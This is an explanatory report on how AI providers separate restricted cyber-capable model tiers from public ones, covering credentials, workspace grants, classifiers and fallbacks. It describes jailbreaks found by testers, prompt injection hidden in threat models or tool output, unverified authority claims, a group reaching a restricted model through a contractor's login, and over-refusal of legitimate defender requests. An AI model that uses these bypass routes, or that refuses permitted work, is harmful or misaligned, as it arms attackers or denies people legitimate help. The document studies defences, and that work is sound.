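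A program cannot press a button on a hardware key, so it usually identifies itself with an API key. Many API keys never expire, so one that a programmer published by accident in January may still work in December. Anthropic accepts API keys for Defense Access in the Claude Console, its site for API customers, only if they expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, and a key found in last month's code will have expired.

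Short-lived workload credentials replace permanent API keys. The cloud service that runs a program confirms its identity, and Anthropic issues a token that soon expires. Programmers then have no permanent key to publish by mistake, though an attacker who controls the program's server can keep requesting new tokens. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access in the Console on 15 December, and already requires Red Team Access and Specialized Access customers to turn them off there.

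These measures don't stop malware from stealing a session after the user logs in. Anthropic therefore requires members of the two higher tiers to work on devices that their organisation controls and to limit outgoing network connections. For Specialized Access, the devices must also have malware protection. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so someone who steals a credential must also find a way to send requests through the customer's network.

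Seat caps prevent access from spreading gradually through a company. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If an organisation exceeds its cap in the Console, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until it removes someone. However, the cap applies to accounts rather than people. Two colleagues who share a login use one seat, so a tight cap may even encourage sharing.

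The remaining control limits where a grant works. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a grant applies only to the workspaces an administrator chooses. A workspace is a section of an organisation's Console account with its own members and credentials. For the cyber programme, the administrator cannot choose the default workspace, where unrelated work tends to collect. Roles limit grants in the same way on Enterprise plans, and OpenAI has a similar rule for API projects. As a result, a thief who steals a login or key from another part of the company gets only the public tier.

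Anthropic can check some of these controls itself. For example, it keeps a workspace inactive until its API keys meet the rules. It relies on what the organisation tells it about other controls, including background checks on staff and the security of their devices.

### One bank's set-up

Marlow Bank, a fictional company, has 600 developers, a customer-service chatbot, 40 security analysts and eight testers who attack its own systems. The bank holds Defense Access and Red Team Access through the Claude Console. Its administrator leaves the developers in the default workspace, puts the chatbot in a second one, and assigns neither workspace a grant. The analysts share a third workspace, which has Defense Access, with a program that sorts malware. The testers have a fourth workspace with Red Team Access and work only on the bank's laptops.

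A developer uploads the chatbot's API key to a public website, and a reseller adds it to a pool. Strangers can then use Claude at the bank's expense, but only with the standard safeguards. If the administrator had put the chatbot and the analysts in the same workspace, those strangers would have had Defense Access.

An analyst then follows a link to a fake login page, but their passkey does not work there. A week later, the malware-sorting program writes one of its tokens to a log file, but the token expires before anyone outside the bank reads the file. Each mistake could have leaked Defense Access under a weaker set-up.

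The seat cap does little to keep the group small at Marlow. Anthropic counts the bank's five administrators as well as its testers, but the bank still uses only 13 of its 75 seats and could add 62 more people. The group is limited more by the rule that only members of the team named in the bank's application may join.

### Would these controls have stopped the April case?

The answer depends on whether the contractor's worker had permission to use Mythos Preview. The table covers both cases, on the assumption that the vendor's systems had the same controls that Anthropic and OpenAI now apply to vetted customers.

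| Control | Worker had no permission for Mythos | Worker had permission for Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login or hardware key | No, because the worker's login was genuine | No, but sharing the login would have been harder |
| Seven-day keys or short-lived credentials | No, because the worker could get new ones | No, but friends with a copy would have needed new ones |
| Managed devices or approved network addresses | Might have blocked friends on their own computers, but not the worker | Same |
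| Seat cap | No | No, if the friends used the worker's account |
| Grant tied to one workspace or role | Yes, if the system checked it on every request | No |

If the worker had no permission for Mythos, enforcing permissions correctly would probably have stopped the group on the first day. A guessed address is useful only if the system there accepts any valid login. In the Console today, a customer who requests a restricted model from the wrong workspace gets an error. Among other measures, Underhill recommends addresses that outsiders cannot predict. These would slow down someone who is guessing, but another data breach could reveal them too.

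If the worker did have permission, no control in the table would have stopped them from using Mythos on the group's behalf. But expiring keys would have made sharing more work. If the group had copied a seven-day key, it would have needed at least one replacement to keep its access from 7 to 21 April. Each replacement would have given the worker another chance to reconsider and Anthropic another chance to notice.

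Six months after the group got in, Anthropic wrote its current rules for customers who join its cyber programme. A contractor that tests unreleased models does not have to be one of those customers, so the rules may not protect the kind of system the group reportedly used.

### Insiders, contractors and whole-team access

A willing insider is the hardest case. Marlow's testers have passed background checks and use approved laptops, but any of them could write an exploit for a friend and send it from a personal phone. Monitoring may catch an insider who makes unusual requests. In April there would have been fewer such requests to detect, because the group deliberately asked for ordinary things like websites.

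Contractors make the problem worse because a provider then depends on other companies' security decisions. In Bloomberg's account, the group combined a login from one company with information that had leaked from Mercor. It isn't clear that either would have been enough alone, and Anthropic did not run either company's systems. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, notes that AI companies commonly use contractors to test their models, so removing them all would be disruptive. A provider could instead give each contractor access only to the model it is testing, and end that access when the test ends.

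Providers also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access, and asked them to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but did not say whether anyone unqualified had gained access. Strong login security, such as a hardware key, would not have helped, because it protects an account even if the provider approved it by mistake.

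Anthropic's Team plans carry a more predictable risk, because they give Defense Access to every user. Suppose a web design company has 30 employees, two of whom do security work, and each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If only those two had Defense Access, a thief's chance of getting it that year would be about 2%. With all 30 covered, the chance is about 26%, assuming the thefts are independent. The company can avoid the extra risk by moving to an Enterprise plan or an API account, where it can give access to those two people alone.

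## Can a developer's permissions reach the developer's customers?

A vetted company can leak a restricted capability without a break-in by letting customers type into a product built on its approved account. The product sends each request with the company's credentials, so the provider treats the request as the company's and applies the company's access tier.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with a permission that its user lacks, and the user gets it to use that permission for them. The programmer Norm Hardy published an example in 1988. A compiler (a program that translates code) could write to a protected folder because it recorded usage statistics there. The folder also held a file of billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes, and when one user chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The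 system had checked that the compiler could write there, but not whose request it was carrying out.

### One request through a vetted company's product

Harrow Security, a fictional company, has Red Team Access for its own testers. It also sells a chat assistant that explains security alerts to customers. An engineer connects the assistant to the testers' workspace because it is already set up. A customer named Lee then asks the assistant for a working exploit for a flaw in someone else's web server.

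1. The assistant adds Lee's message to Harrow's system prompt, which tells the model to help with security alerts.
2. It sends both to Anthropic with Harrow's credential.
3. Anthropic checks the credential and finds a valid grant for Red Team Access.
4. The safety classifiers use that tier's looser settings and let the request through.
5. The model writes the exploit, and the assistant shows it to Lee.

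Anthropic's checks on Harrow were all correct, but none of them covered Lee. The only remaining safeguard was the model, which might have refused because Harrow's system prompt limits it to alerts.

Harrow can fix the mistake by moving the assistant to a workspace without a grant, as Anthropic advises, so that Lee gets the public safeguards. Some accounts can't be divided this way. For example, Anthropic tells customers on Team plans not to serve outsiders from the same organisation without approval. In early October, Anthropic also applied approved access to every workspace in a linked account on its AWS platform, so a company there would have needed a separate account for its customers. OpenAI ties each approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

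The problem can also arise inside a company, for example when a bot with the security team's permissions posts answers in a chat channel that everyone reads. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that software should check the permissions of everyone who will see an answer and include only what every one of them is allowed to see. Harrow could apply that rule to Lee, but Anthropic could not, because it does not know Lee exists.

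### What vetted companies may offer their customers

A hospital without its own security team may need a firm like Harrow to use a restricted model on its behalf. By default, Anthropic's cyber programme covers only internal use, meaning work on the approved organisation's own code and systems. External use needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic divides external use into three classes, and the table gives the status of each in early December 2026.

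| Class | What it is | What customers can direct | What customers see | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The company's staff use Claude to do security work for a customer | Nothing in the model; they deal with the staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open |
| Constrained product | Customers use a defensive tool built on the model | They can start or configure the tool, but not instruct the model | The tool's results, not the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
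| Unconstrained product | Any other product for customers, such as a chat assistant | They may be able to prompt the model | They may see its answers as written | Not open |

In early October Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services, and it began accepting them for constrained products later in the autumn. Harrow's assistant is an unconstrained product, so Harrow had no way to get approval for it.

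Anthropic has not given a specific reason for keeping that class closed, but it considers giving someone direct access to a model much riskier than giving them a finished result, which would explain the decision. An unconstrained product gives direct access to people Anthropic has never vetted. To approve one, Anthropic would have to trust the product's developer to choose its customers well, or rely on the model and its filters to stop customers who should not have access.

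A company that wants to run a managed service must explain who operates the model and what customers receive. It must also make six security commitments and have a company officer sign off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. It is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass capabilities on or repurpose them. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its access altogether. Violations may be hard to detect because a customer's question can look much like one from the firm's own testers, so the threat works best against firms with a reputation to protect.

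### Claude Security as a constrained product

Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, is an example of a constrained product. Anthropic runs it and so does not have to apply for permission, but the design follows the same principle. Anthropic says the scans now use Mythos 5.2. A customer can connect up to eight collections of code. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the entry for each flaw gives its location and severity, how an attacker would reach and exploit it, and how to fix it.

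Customers can also chat about the results or open Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write the fix, but both run on models their organisation can already use.

The results are still sensitive, because someone with a copy of another company's code could scan it and learn how to attack that company. Anthropic's terms allow customers to scan only code that they own and have the rights to scan, which rules out most open-source projects. But for code stored outside the code-hosting site GitHub, the customer supplies an address and an access token, which show that the customer can read the code but don't prove ownership.

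Customers can also influence the scan by editing a threat model, a document that describes how their software runs and which risks they accept. Claude uses this document to decide what to flag. A customer could try to hide instructions for the model in the document or in the code. The fixed format of the results limits what the customer could obtain this way, but the model might still follow the instructions.

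### Cursor and permissions that belong to the customer

Third-party platforms can avoid the confused deputy problem by using the customer's permission instead of their own. Cursor is a coding tool that runs on models from several companies. In August 2026, its *Cyber Safeguards* described how customers on Cursor's Enterprise plan could join Anthropic's cyber programme. An administrator creates a group for the security team and applies through Cursor, but the agreement is between the customer and Anthropic, and Cursor doesn't set its terms or take on any of its obligations.

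After Anthropic approves the group, the administrator can turn on a Cyber option for certain Opus models. Only that group's members get the looser safeguards. Cursor cannot apply its usual privacy setting to them, because Anthropic's terms for the programme govern how long the data from these requests is kept.

This arrangement is safer than a single approval for all of Cursor, which would have given every Cursor customer the same access, but it also made access harder to get. In a Cursor forum thread titled *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complained that the blocks had made Opus 4.8 almost unusable. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, but the developer couldn't find an option to do so. Cursor replied that it was working on one and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

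### The instruction hierarchy

Most developers never apply for a restricted tier, but they can still change what a model will do. For example, a developer building a hospital tool might write in the system prompt that the users are nurses who need plain answers about dangerous drug doses. The model may then answer questions it would handle more cautiously in a public app. The provider has not checked that the users are nurses, and a visitor who picks up a nurse's tablet gets the same answers.

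OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives OpenAI's own system-level instructions the highest priority, followed by the developer's, the user's, and then any in tool output. Tool output is text that the model reads while it works, such as a web page.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule step by step. It starts with every possible answer and goes through the roles from highest to lowest, keeping only the answers that satisfy each role's instructions. If no answer would remain, it ignores that role's conflicting instructions and keeps the previous set. Suppose a provider forbids exploit code, a developer asks for answers in English, and a user asks for an exploit. No answer can satisfy both the provider and the user, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user instead wants a short explanation of an alert, the model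 can follow all three instructions.

Models do not follow this order as reliably as ordinary software enforces permissions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some tests, the system prompt set a rule, such as a forbidden word, and the user tried to get the model to break it. The models kept the rule 84.6% of the time on average. Among the 12 models compared in detail, the rate ranged from 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 98.3% for GPT 5.4. In other tests, a tool's output contained instructions that the user had not given, and the models resisted them 69.6% of the time.

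Compliance depended heavily on the type of rule. Models stayed on a permitted topic 97.1% of the time, which is encouraging for a product like Harrow's, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. Average compliance on one set of tests rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when McCauley and colleagues added firmer wording, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule.

Training can strengthen the hierarchy too. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept searching for messages that would make it disobey a higher-ranking role. Its score for following the developer over the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but its score for following the system over the developer stayed at 0.86, so it got no better at holding developers to the provider's limits. It also became slightly less useful in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell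 from 0.71 to 0.66.

Some newer models do much better against direct attacks. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker wrote, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. It failed on 3.77% of attacks that arrived in emails, files or other material. But customers of a chat product can keep trying. At a 0.05% success rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

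Developers who choose a small downloadable model may get no working hierarchy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others treated the two alike. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. The tests used harmless rules about format, wording and style, so models may behave differently when safety is at stake.

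### Claims that nobody has checked

Users can also try to gain permissions by saying who they are. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models and found that they followed instructions more reliably when the wording appealed to authority, expertise or consensus than when the instructions came from a higher-ranking role. Such wording is a poor basis for access, because anyone can claim to be a doctor or to work in security.

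In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to build them. All five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer. Claude refused because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT wrote the questions but concluded that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama accepted the researchers' prepared answers without any proof of identity and declared the claim true.

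The false identity did not give the user any extra access in these tests. Qwen and Mistral replied that it conferred no new privileges, and Llama still refused to reveal passwords and server names. But a model's description of its own rules is weak evidence of how it would treat a harmful request. The danger would also grow if a developer's software granted real permissions based on the model's judgment of who the user is, so Abbas and Xu recommend that a system outside the model always determine identity.

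Claims of permission to do security work have had opposite effects in different tests. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models attacked a test system after researchers told them the work was authorised. In some runs the model refused at first, but no model kept refusing after one reminder of the authorisation. The study did not test other ways of framing the work, so the models might have cooperated without being told it was authorised.

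By contrast, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from real defenders and found that models refused more often when the defenders mentioned their authorisation. Among requests that contained security-sensitive words, models refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not. The models may have treated the mention as a sign of a jailbreak, or defenders may have explained themselves more often when their requests were riskier.

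*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) added claims of authority to harmless prompts without changing anything else. Four small models refused more often when the claims were included, and the effect was much stronger in French than in German. A lawyer who truthfully explains why they need an answer may therefore be less likely to get it.

A model that trusts a user's claim to be a professional helps impostors, while one that distrusts it turns away honest professionals. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction. The paper proposes judging what a request would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. This would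 make answers more consistent but would still not identify who was asking.

Software can enforce permissions better when it gets a user's role from a trusted source. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues gave models rules about which roles could read which parts of a database. The models often ignored those rules, but adding a step that checked each database query against them made refusals more precise. Harrow could use a similar check if it recorded which customers had permission for which tasks.

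### The same model without the app's protections

A provider's own app can have protections that are missing from products other companies build on the same model. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG found that an AI teddy bear from FoloToy, which ran on an OpenAI model, would tell children how to light a fire and where to find pills, and would discuss sexual fetishes. OpenAI said it had blocked FoloToy's access, according to Futurism.

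PIRG then tested how AI companies vet developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use, including whether PIRG planned to build a product for minors. PIRG still built a simulated teddy bear for children on Anthropic's platform, as well as on Google's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Each took less than 15 minutes, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

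These test products show that an age limit in an app does not protect a child who uses the model through someone else's product. They do not show whether the providers would have noticed a toy on sale. *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, announced that two US senators had asked the Federal Trade Commission in March 2026 to investigate how toy companies market such products. Their request put the responsibility on the toy makers, although the AI companies had also given developers access after asking few questions.

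Cybersecurity protections also differ between Codex and the API. In spring 2026, Codex passed high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. In the API, OpenAI may instead return an error or suspend access. It also expects developers whose software can take sensitive security actions to check each action against what the customer has authorised, ask a person about risky or unclear ones, and block any that nobody can review.

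OpenAI also encourages developers to attach a separate identifier to each customer's requests. If one customer triggers the safeguards, OpenAI can then suspend that customer after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the developer's whole organisation may lose access. This gives developers a strong reason to tell their customers apart, but the identifier is only a label that the developer assigns. It lets OpenAI link a customer's requests without learning who the customer is.

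## How well do filters separate two versions of the same model?

Claude Fable, which anyone can use, runs on the same model as Claude Mythos but has stricter safeguards. An outsider can therefore reach that model without a borrowed account or a careless developer, and every harmful request the safeguards miss is a leak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of one ability the safeguards have to block. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into exploits. With some of the browser's usual defences left out, it wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 could do the same without the safeguards.

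The model's own training stops some requests. Anthropic tested it with the filters off, using harmful requests from 16 policy areas. The model avoided giving harmful help in 94.7% of cases through the API, and in 99.5% with the system prompt from Anthropic's app. Anthropic graded strictly, and the model did worse than Claude Opus 5 mainly on questions about illegal drugs, so these results are weak evidence about hacking. But if the model helped with one exploit request in twenty, the access tier would protect very little. Mythos 5.1 is also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot check. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on safety classifiers to separate Fable from Mythos.

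Anthropic was already using the basic design in 2025, before Fable, when it ran classifiers in real time and exempted some users from them. But according to Axios, in April 2026 the company considered no existing safeguards strong enough for a public Mythos-class model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before Fable 5 launched in June.

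### The path of a request

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Fable 5.1 for a program that exploits a flaw in a web server.

1. A probe checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. The probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, and it screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags the conversation, a classifier examines it. The classifier is a separate language model, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.
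3. If the system blocks the request, Fable does not answer it. On most interfaces an Opus model answers instead, which is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.
4. The user sees a notice that a different model has taken over.

The classifiers check answers as well as questions, so they can still intervene when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous reply. Using two stages avoids running a second language model on every conversation, but the classifier never examines a conversation that the probe fails to flag.

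Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added variations that resembled the jailbreaks it worried about most. It also had automated attackers generate new attempts and trained the classifiers on those. It gave the most weight to long tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

A fallback protects a capability only if the second model lacks it or has effective filters of its own. Fable 5.1 falls back to Opus 4.8, which is much weaker than Mythos 5.1 at hacking. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 would have. An outsider using Fable 5.1 for such tasks would therefore gain almost nothing over Opus 4.8, which anyone can already use.

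Honest users learn from the notice why an answer may be weaker than they expected, but attackers also learn from it that an attempt has failed. At launch, Anthropic planned to omit the notice for one category, requests for help with developing frontier AI models, for which Fable would have given less effective help. Willison drew attention to this plan, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism the company switched to a visible fallback, and it updated its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 11 June, two days after the launch.

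Most users rarely see the notice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback on any subject. This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so it is not an error rate. It also averages over very different users. A novelist might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one in most conversations about work.

### The safety margin

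A filter has to set a cutoff among requests that look more or less dangerous. Anthropic sorted these requests into four classes when it returned Fable 5 to service in July 2026.

| Class of request | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development | Block |
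| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Security professionals do the work in the second class every day, so Anthropic blocks it for the public but unlocks it through vetting.

Most of the third class falls in what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose people send 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, with higher scores for those that look more dangerous. The provider can block only requests that score at least 80, or add a margin and block everything that scores at least 40.

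| | Block from 80 | Block from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 80 | 97 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 3 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 99 | 990 |
| Harmless requests allowed | 9,801 | 8,910 |

The lower threshold prevents 17 leaks and blocks 891 more harmless requests, or about 52 for each leak prevented. More than nine in ten of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. A fallback makes this easier to accept, because those people still get an answer from a fairly good model.

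The margin matters even more for attacks that take several steps. If an attack needs three harmful requests in a row, and each passes or fails independently, all three pass about once in 125 attempts at the higher threshold and about once in 37,000 at the lower one. With a universal jailbreak, the requests are not independent. Testers put so much effort into looking for one because a technique that gets the first request through will probably work on the next two.

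A margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the filter mostly unlocks requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution, and needs a better technique to reach exploit writing.

Anthropic made Fable 5's margin larger than in any earlier launch, and kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. The margin also affects scores on ordinary benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The underlying model is identical, so the difference probably comes from tasks that the safeguards handed to a weaker model. Anthropic found a smaller difference for version 5.2 on a test of scientific computing, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%.

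### What testers found

Fable's filters work very well against people who make no effort to get around them. In Anthropic's launch tests, with the fallback switched off, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. In another test, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught so many of the harmful examples that the test can no longer measure improvement. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

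Skilled attackers are a harder test. Before the launch, outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. But according to SC Media, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two days, it had extended the technique to multi-step malicious tasks in which the model used software tools. It did not get Fable to complete a long attack from start to finish.

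The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because it had little time to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Even so, its result makes the 1,000 hours of bounty testing less reassuring, since a few specialists may find what a large group of bounty hunters missed. The bounty result also covers only universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak would still be a leak, and it may be enough for an attacker who wants a single exploit.

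Anthropic also uses an automated attacker, a language model without safety training that can keep trying for longer than most people would. It gets 400 turns to make the protected model complete a hacking task, is told when the filters block it, and can go back to an earlier point to try again. A program then checks whether the task succeeded. Most tasks in the launch version were simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. At the time, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the live system on more complex and realistic tasks.

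For Fable 5.1, Anthropic improved the test's security and checking, replaced some tasks, and ran the test eight times on each model. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, but the model behind the filter had improved. Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 88.4% of the Firefox trials, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98.0%. A filter that misses the same share of requests therefore exposes somewhat more capability with each new version.

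Three outside organisations also tested Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic's policy allows what Fable did in all of them. Fable found and repaired a flaw in one, and supplied only material such as fixes and explanations in the other ten. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical parts of the attack.

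These four cases are hard to classify because none of Fable's answers was restricted, yet the testers ended up with something the public tier is meant to withhold. A filter that judges requests by their content will struggle to detect a purpose that no request reveals. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable. If so, the testers gained almost nothing from Fable's help. Anthropic could check this prediction by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone.

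10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some written by hand and some automated, and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, trained on real attack techniques, to seek exploits for 24 pieces of code with known flaws. It got no working exploit, though Fable identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, as the policy permits. The attacker also asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

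Zero leaks in 100 questions is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If the true rate were 3%, a test of 100 independent questions would still show no leaks about one time in 20. With millions of users, even a rate well below 3% could produce many leaks.

Anthropic concluded that jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but possible. It had found no jailbreak of "critical" severity, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective on many tasks and much more powerful than existing tools. Less serious jailbreaks may still exist. Anthropic reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Most of the remaining evidence comes from Anthropic or from testers working with it. These testers have good access to the system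 but usually examine it for only days or weeks before a launch, while attackers can keep working on it for as long as the model is on sale.

A biology request that the filters miss can expose more in version 5.2 than it could in September. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers to everyone, is the same model as Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 still made frequent errors of judgement, and no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

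### How the border moves

Anthropic has repeatedly changed what Fable's filters block. It tightened them at the end of June, after researchers at Amazon reported a bypass, and the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Since then it has mostly loosened them.

The biology filter was the first to change. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked because Anthropic could not yet separate dangerous questions from useful ones reliably enough, and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 7 August, describes how the company narrowed the filter. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to allow and block, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier,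 and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks, in which an Opus model answers instead of Fable, fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms and help doctors with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so professional researchers gained little. In September Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as a fall in blocks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Neither description includes the share of harmful requests that the new filter misses.

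Anthropic changed its rule for blocking cybersecurity requests with Fable 5.1. In July it had aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. That rule depended on what competitors' models could do, which changes every few weeks and cannot be determined from a request. Fable 5.1's filters follow a simpler rule. In addition to exploit writing, they block searches for flaws in compiled programs but not in source code (the form in which programmers write software), because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it.

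One of Anthropic's tests supports drawing the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. The company gave its models about 830 starting points in open-source software and asked them to find a flaw and develop it into an attack. Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The models differed much more in how far they could exploit a flaw. Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. The public could already use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, so allowing the same use of Fable 5.1 gave them little new capability. However, Anthropic chose starting points where it knew a crash was possible, so the test may miss an advantage in finding the most obscure flaws.

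After this change, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interrupted the average Claude Code session about 60% less often than Fable 5's. Part of the drop came from the new rule, which allowed requests in Fable 5.1 that Fable 5 was right to block. The rest could come from a more accurate classifier or a smaller margin. Only better accuracy reduces mistaken blocks without letting more restricted work through. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did.

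### Would a separate public model leak less?

A separate public model leaks less only if it is less capable than the restricted one, and GPT-5.5 is probably not much weaker than GPT-5.5-Cyber. Claude Opus 5 was a better example of a weaker public model when Mythos 5.1 came out. Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 131 of the 250 Firefox trials, compared with 245 for Mythos 5.1. A complete failure of Opus 5's filters would still have been serious, but it would have exposed about half as much capability on this test as the same failure in Fable 5.1.

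In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 filters about as robust as Fable 5.1's, with a temporarily wider margin. Opus 5.5 needed them because, in tests without them, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A provider that relies on its public model being weaker must therefore either hold back each improvement in that model's hacking ability or add a strong filter when it catches up.

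Holding back improvements from the public model would also affect people who never ask about security, because a model that can repair a difficult bug has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Programmers would get less help all the time. Anthropic instead uses a shared model with a filter, which gives programmers the full model in the great majority of sessions and a weaker one when a request looks dangerous. The drawback is that more capability leaks whenever the filter fails.

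## Can the separation be built into the model itself?

Fable's filters have to judge every request correctly because the model behind them can do the restricted work. If the public model lacked the skill, a request that got past the filter would get a poor answer, and so would a jailbreak. Researchers have tried to build such models in several ways, from training a separate model for each group of users to switching off parts of a shared one.

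Most of these methods change pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text and its weights are corrected slightly after each prediction. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so a model that has never learned virology has a high loss on virology papers. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training after pretraining, and attackers can use it to restore capabilities that the developer removed.

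### Separate models trained on filtered data

A developer can remove dual-use text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists this data filtering among five current safeguards. Filtering creates a tier only if the developer also trains an unfiltered model for vetted users.

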